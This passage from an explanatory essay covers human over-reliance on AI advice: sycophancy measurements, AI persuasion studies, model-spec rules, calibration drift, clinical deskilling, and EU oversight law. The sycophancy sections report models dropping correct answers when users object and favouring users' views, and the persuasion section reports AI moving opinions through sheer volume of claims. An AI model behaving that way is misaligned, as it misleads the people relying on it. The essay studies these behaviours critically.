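Some wrong answers also came with explanations that contradicted them. One reply stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained such contradictions and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Software could look for contradictions and highlight them for the user.

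### Marking the doubtful part

If a reply contains many claims, it seems sensible to mark the uncertain ones. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this on 192 people, using medical questions and an AI that was again right half the time. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the others saw either one score for the whole reply, a score for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

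| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |

The diagram made people check less without making them more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated studying it as a form of checking. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI to 73% but also didn't improve accuracy. A single score for the whole reply made people less sure of their own answers but did not significantly change how often they agreed or checked.

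The three displays differed in level of detail, but the researchers also calculated and drew the uncertainty differently in each one. They did not recalibrate the scores, and the word-level scores measured how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely a claim was to be true. A better test would mark only the one or two claims that matter, show recalibrated scores for them, and count how many errors people catch.

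### When the assistant gives way

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Under the comparison rule, it is over-reliance by the model, because the model adopts the user's answer even when the user is less likely to be right.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) collects several measurements from 2025. In one study of medical and mathematical questions, models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, and in 14.7% they changed a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. In another, models from seven families agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated it.

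*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and the imbalance showed no clear trend from older to newer models.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of the problem in 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version further trained as an assistant did drop answers. When the user named an alternative, most of these assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. An advisor following the comparison rule would give up the loosely held ones far more readily.

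An assistant's agreement is less informative when the assistant sometimes defers to the user. Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the assistant on 80%, with independent errors. The user answers first, and in some share of the cases where the assistant would have disagreed, it adopts the user's answer, whether or not its own was right.

| Gives way in | Agrees with the user | User is right when it agrees |
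|---|---|---|
| None of the disagreements | 56% | 86% |
| Half | 78% | 69% |
| All | 100% | 60% |

If the assistant always adopts the user's view, its agreement is not evidence that the user is right. Users can avoid this problem by asking a neutral question before revealing what they think. A designer who wants a record of the user's first answer can have the interface store it and hide it from the model until the model has replied.

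Training a model never to defer to the user would cause the opposite problem, because the user is sometimes right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing the user's influence can make a model less reliable if the model also stops responding to good evidence. Its experiments on changing models' behaviour were preliminary, but they provide a sensible test of whether a correction for sycophancy reduces changes from right to wrong answers without reducing changes from wrong to right.

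### Persuasion without correctness

An assistant can also move people too far towards its own view. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' opinions on British policy in written conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

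The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

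These systems had instructions to persuade, and policy opinions have no answer key, so the study could not measure over-reliance. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But the result fits the finding that longer explanations raise confidence without helping people spot errors. A user's growing conviction during a long conversation is weak evidence that the assistant is right. A designer should test short and long replies on questions the assistant gets wrong, and shorten the replies if the longer ones mainly lead users to accept more errors.

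Personalised messages might add to the effect, but the evidence conflicts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive, and another in which personalisation made only a small difference.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish rules for how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "Don't be sycophantic", "Express uncertainty" and a rule to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The last two are guidelines, the kind of rule that users and companies building on the model can most easily override.

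An assistant that expresses uncertainty shows how likely it is to be right, and by asking clarifying questions it can learn something about how likely the user is to be right. But none of the listed rules requires it to compare the two. It could follow them all and still leave the comparison to the user, whose self-confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models comes closer to the idea of warranted trust. It asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also allows that people may depend on an AI as they do on a good encyclopedia, provided the AI is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is.

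Models may fall short of their published rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. More than a year after the rule against sycophancy appeared, OpenAI's models were still among the 102 that favoured the user's initial leaning.

### A conversation in which each side knows something

Suppose a gardener wants blue hydrangeas and asks an assistant how much lime to add to the soil. The assistant replies that soil in that region is usually acidic, which favours blue flowers, and that lime would make it less acidic and turn them pink. The gardener disputes both points, saying that a test kit showed the soil is alkaline and that a neighbour swears lime turns hydrangeas blue.

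The gardener has better evidence about the soil, and the assistant has better evidence about lime. Suppose the assistant first gave alkaline soil a 30% chance, and that such kits are right 90% of the time. The new odds are

(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 3.9 to 1, or 79%

The assistant should change its mind. On lime, suppose it was 97% sure, and that neighbours are right about such things 60% of the time. The new odds are

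(0.97 ÷ 0.03) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) = 21.6 to 1, or 96%

Here it should hardly move. A well-calibrated reply might be:

"I'd trust your test kit over my estimate, because it measured your soil and I was guessing from the region. If the soil is alkaline, the flowers will probably be pink. I'm confident lime won't help, because it makes soil less acid and hydrangeas need acid soil to turn blue. I don't know whether your variety can change colour. White ones generally don't turn blue. What does the label say?"

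A sycophantic assistant would have accepted both objections and recommended lime, while one trained never to give way would have kept insisting that the soil was acidic. Neither the gardener nor the assistant has good evidence about the variety, so the assistant suggests checking the label instead of choosing between two guesses.

If the gardener only repeats that the neighbour is certain, the 96% should not change. A report that the neighbour's own flowers turned blue after liming would be new evidence, but weak, because that garden's soil may have been very acid to begin with. A real assistant will rarely have a figure like 90% for a test kit, but it can ask how the gardener used the kit, since three samples from different parts of the bed deserve more weight than one.

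## Keeping the system accurate, honest and accountable in long use

The comparison rule uses estimates from past cases, and these estimates become less accurate as the AI, its users and the cases change. Suppose a hospital finds that its diagnostic AI is right 85% of the time when it states 90% confidence, while a doctor is right 80% of the time on the same cases, so the rule favours the AI. The vendor then releases a new version that is right only 75% of the time at that stated confidence. Until somebody recalibrates the software, it will still report 85%, and a doctor who follows the rule on such cases will be right 5 percentage points less often than when deciding alone.

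The estimate of the person's accuracy is harder to keep current, because their recorded decisions reflect the AI's advice. In the earlier example, someone who was right 70% of the time without help reached about 75% with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Software that treated those final answers as the person's own would overstate their ability by about 5 points. On a type of case where the AI was right 73% of the time, the software would wrongly favour the person.

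Some outcomes never become known. A doctor who sends a patient home may not hear that the patient's mole was malignant, and a bank can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The cases with known answers are therefore not a random sample, and accuracy measured on them may not hold for the rest.

### Keeping the estimates current

The most direct way to measure unaided ability is to withhold advice on a random sample of cases. If a doctor sees 1,000 cases a year and 5% come without advice, the hospital gets 50 unaided answers, enough to estimate an accuracy of 70% to within about 13 percentage points. At the accuracies above, withholding advice would cause about three extra mistakes a year. Asking the doctor to answer before seeing the advice would avoid most of these mistakes, but people may try less hard when they know help is coming. This method also doesn't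 work when the AI comments continuously during a live examination.

Recalibration needs fresh cases with known answers after every update, so a hospital has to know when its system is updated. ACP Gastroenterology's *Statement offers pragmatic foundation on use of AI in GI endoscopy* (2025) summarises ten recommendations from the World Endoscopy Organization, an international body for doctors who examine the digestive tract with cameras. One recommendation is transparency about AI systems' algorithm updates and performance.

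A drift alarm warns the hospital when the AI's accuracy seems to have fallen. Suppose the AI is normally right 85% of the time, and the alarm sounds if it gets 25 or more wrong in a batch of 100. If accuracy stays at 85%, the alarm sounds in about 0.6% of batches. If accuracy drops to 75%, it sounds in about 54% of batches, so the hospital would typically notice after around 200 cases. A lower limit would detect the drop sooner but cause more false alarms.

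When outcomes arrive late, the hospital can track how often the AI agrees with people's first answers. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, a doctor who is right 75% of the time would agree with this AI 67.5% of the time, and 62.5% after the AI's accuracy dropped. But agreement would fall just as far if the AI stayed the same and the doctor's accuracy dropped to 68%, so a drop in agreement doesn't show which of them got worse. Users can also report errors they notice, though *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that reporting must not add much to doctors' work.

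### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible polyps (small growths) on the screen as the doctor looks. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how well doctors did without this help once they were used to it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the researchers looked back at colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer. All the examinations in the comparison took place without AI.

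| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

Detection fell by 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). HMP Global Learning Network reports that exposure to AI still predicted lower detection (odds ratio 0.69) in a model that also included patients' age and sex.

However, nobody assigned doctors or patients to the two periods at random. Seasonal changes, longer-term trends or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall. In the second period the doctors were using AI for other patients, so the patients examined without it may have been unusual in ways that age and sex don't capture. The Decoder adds that the study covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors.

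A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
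|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03) in a model that allowed for differences between doctors. The 36.3% from that phase is weak evidence of lasting improvement because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in it.

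For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The comparison rule depends on how well people do alone while the AI is in regular use, so it needs measurements like those in the Polish study. Any loss may come more from changes in attention than in knowledge. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI.

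Other studies are more encouraging but no more conclusive. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, and an accompanying editorial was titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors might have improved over that time anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors. Because the results are mixed, a hospital has good reason to measure its own doctors' unaided detection before deciding whether it has a problem.

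### Accuracy today and ability tomorrow

AI can prevent people from acquiring skills, even if it doesn't erode the ones they have. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor runs. The doctor interprets the results, sometimes wrongly, and learns what a test means only by using it.

In one example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in predicting a disease, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Each test the doctor runs adds (true weight − believed weight)² to the expected squared error, and each test the doctor skips adds (true weight)². Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once.

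| Tests chosen | Error, first patient | Error, each later patient | Total for three patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second and third | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.2725 |
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 |

Leaving out the first test is better for the first patient because the doctor badly overrates that test. By the third patient, the benefit of teaching the doctor has outweighed the initial loss. The choice depends on how much weight the algorithm gives to later patients. With these numbers, if each patient counts for less than 64% as much as the one before, the algorithm will never choose the most informative test, and the doctor will never learn to use it.

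In this model, an algorithm can do as well as possible by recommending the same tests every time if the tests are statistically independent. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) shows that when tests are correlated, an AI that doesn't vary its recommendations enough for people to learn can do arbitrarily worse than one that varies them at first. For example, if an AI always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures, the doctor never learns how much oxygen readings matter.

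Selective advice may help people learn as well as decide. In the experiment on defendants described earlier, Noti and Chen also looked at the predictions people made before seeing any advice. The share of these predictions that were at least as accurate as the algorithm's rose over time only when people saw the advice selectively, either when the program chose to show it or when it was, in hindsight, more accurate than their own prediction. The algorithm's estimate was the only feedback participants got.

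Regular practice without AI is another option, and The Decoder reports that experts have called for it. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how people use the advice. Suppose constant advice would lower the unaided accuracy of the person in the earlier example from 70% to 64%. If they used the advice in the same way as before, their accuracy with it would fall from 75.4% to 71.2%. If working alone on one case in ten prevented all of this loss, their overall accuracy would be 74.8%. Practice would improve overall accuracy if it prevented more than about a sixth of the loss.

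Someone who accepted all the AI's answers would get 80% right, whatever their skill. The same practice would lower their accuracy by a full point and help only when the AI was unavailable. Practising on past cases would avoid putting current patients at a disadvantage, but it might not restore a doctor's attention during a live examination.

### Steering people without telling them

Hiding or delaying advice influences people who may not know why the screen does it. Critics could call this manipulation, because anchoring changes people's answers without giving them a reason. Noti and colleagues ask whether an algorithm is also manipulative when it recommends a less informative test because the doctor understands it better. They find no formal distinction between simplifying a problem for someone and manipulating them, but they object more when the less informative test is costly or invasive.

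Every layout steers people. Showing the AI's recommendation immediately, for example, anchors everyone to it, including those who would do better alone. Designers therefore have to choose a layout, but not every choice is acceptable. Delaying the recommendation is easier to defend if it makes users more accurate than if it makes them use the product more.

The designer can also tell people what the software is doing, with a message such as "You have usually done better than the AI on cases like this, so please answer first." This openness may not reduce accuracy much. In the income experiment, people who saw both their own and the AI's likelihood of being right were almost as accurate as people whom the software asked to answer first when it rated them more likely to be right. A general notice in the terms of use would be much less informative, because people couldn't tell when it applied.

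Users can't ask for a recommendation they don't know exists, which greatly weakens defenders' further argument that the final decision still belongs to the user. A button that reveals the recommendation at any time would let users choose when to see it, although people who always pressed it would lose the benefit of the delay.

When a vendor benefits from use of its AI and also sets the trust signal, somebody independent needs to be able to check the figures it displays. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and a doctor 75%, but the vendor displays 78% for the AI. The doctor defers to the AI and becomes 5 percentage points less accurate. The vendor can still say that every layout influences the choice, that the screen openly compares two figures and that the doctor decides, but none of these replies shows that the figures are correct.

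A hospital could detect the inflated 78% with roughly 250 marked cases. A vendor could get the same result by understating the doctor's ability, which is harder to detect because checking it requires the doctor's unaided answers. The hospital should therefore keep those answers and estimate the doctor's ability itself, or have a third party do so.

The European Union has banned harmful AI-based manipulation and deception since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Knowingly inflating a figure in a way that harmed patients might fall under that ban, but briefly delaying honest advice probably would not.

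### Fair and private records of ability

Estimates of ability can treat equally good people differently. Suppose software gives a group's average the same weight as 20 answers, as in the earlier example of partial pooling. Two new doctors each get 16 of their first 20 cases right, but the average is 75% at one doctor's hospital and 65% at the other's. The software would estimate the first doctor's accuracy at 77.5% and the second's at 72.5%, despite their identical records.

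| Hospital average | Estimate for the new doctor | Advice if the AI is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | (16 + 15) ÷ 40 = 77.5% | Trust yourself |
| 65% | (16 + 13) ÷ 40 = 72.5% | Defer to the AI |

Using group averages may make the estimates more accurate overall, but it lowers the second doctor's estimate because of colleagues' results. The disadvantage could also last, because someone who mostly defers gets less practice. Using one average for everybody would treat the two doctors equally, but the estimates would be somewhat less accurate if the hospitals really differ. A designer should at least check whether the software underestimates skilled people in some groups more often than in others.

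The records are also sensitive, since an employer could use them to judge staff. According to the European Commission's *Employment* page, software that allocates a law firm's work using scores for associates' billing hours, speed and responsiveness counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but a tool that measures progress in voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee does not.

An ability estimate that only the doctor sees is like the training tool, but one that managers use to assign cases or decide promotions is like the law firm's system. A learning-to-defer system that assigns cases by each doctor's predicted accuracy may therefore count as high-risk even if nobody uses it for appraisals.

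Withholding the records from managers can also make the estimates more accurate. Doctors who expect their unaided answers to affect their careers may look things up or ask a colleague first, which would make the estimates of their unaided accuracy too high.

### Who answers for a wrong recommendation

A doctor who follows the comparison rule correctly will still adopt some wrong advice, so judging doctors only by results would punish some for following the best available policy. But if courts always excused doctors who deferred to the AI, doctors would have little reason to speak up when they noticed something it had missed.

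ACP Gastroenterology reports that a World Endoscopy Organization panel of 14 experts from 11 countries wants physicians to use AI within accepted clinical practice and the manufacturer's guidance. The panel also asks professional societies for clear guidance on liability, which suggests that doctors don't yet have enough. The panel's advice doesn't address software that tells doctors whether to trust their own judgement or the AI's.

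One reasonable way to divide responsibility would be by who controls each part of the system. The vendor would answer for the AI's stated confidence, the hospital for keeping the estimates of the doctor's and the AI's accuracy current, and the doctor for ignoring evidence that was available at the time. This would require a record of what the screen showed, both estimates, and any advice the system withheld. The record could protect a doctor who followed a sound recommendation, but a lawyer could also use it against one who overruled the AI for good reasons, so doctors would need a quick way to note those reasons.

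### What the EU AI Act and medical guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, addresses over-reliance. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or override that output.

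These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

In general, a system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. One reason for the delay was the lack of technical standards. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated that month.

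Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal because, like the warning in the skin-lesion experiment, it doesn't show people which recommendation to doubt. Article 14 doesn't mention under-reliance, which does more harm when the AI is far more accurate than the person. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

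Guidance from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy comes closer to the problems the comparison rule addresses. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, published online in December 2025, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues tell doctors to learn about algorithm aversion as well as automation bias, and not to rely exclusively on AI. Their statements are expert opinion, because they found no prospective studies to base them on.

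The society also recommends monitoring quality measures, such as the adenoma detection rate, before, during and after the introduction of AI. A hospital that monitored only examinations with AI could miss a loss of unaided skill, because the AI might keep the detection rate high. It would need to record the rate for examinations without AI separately, as Budzyń and colleagues did.
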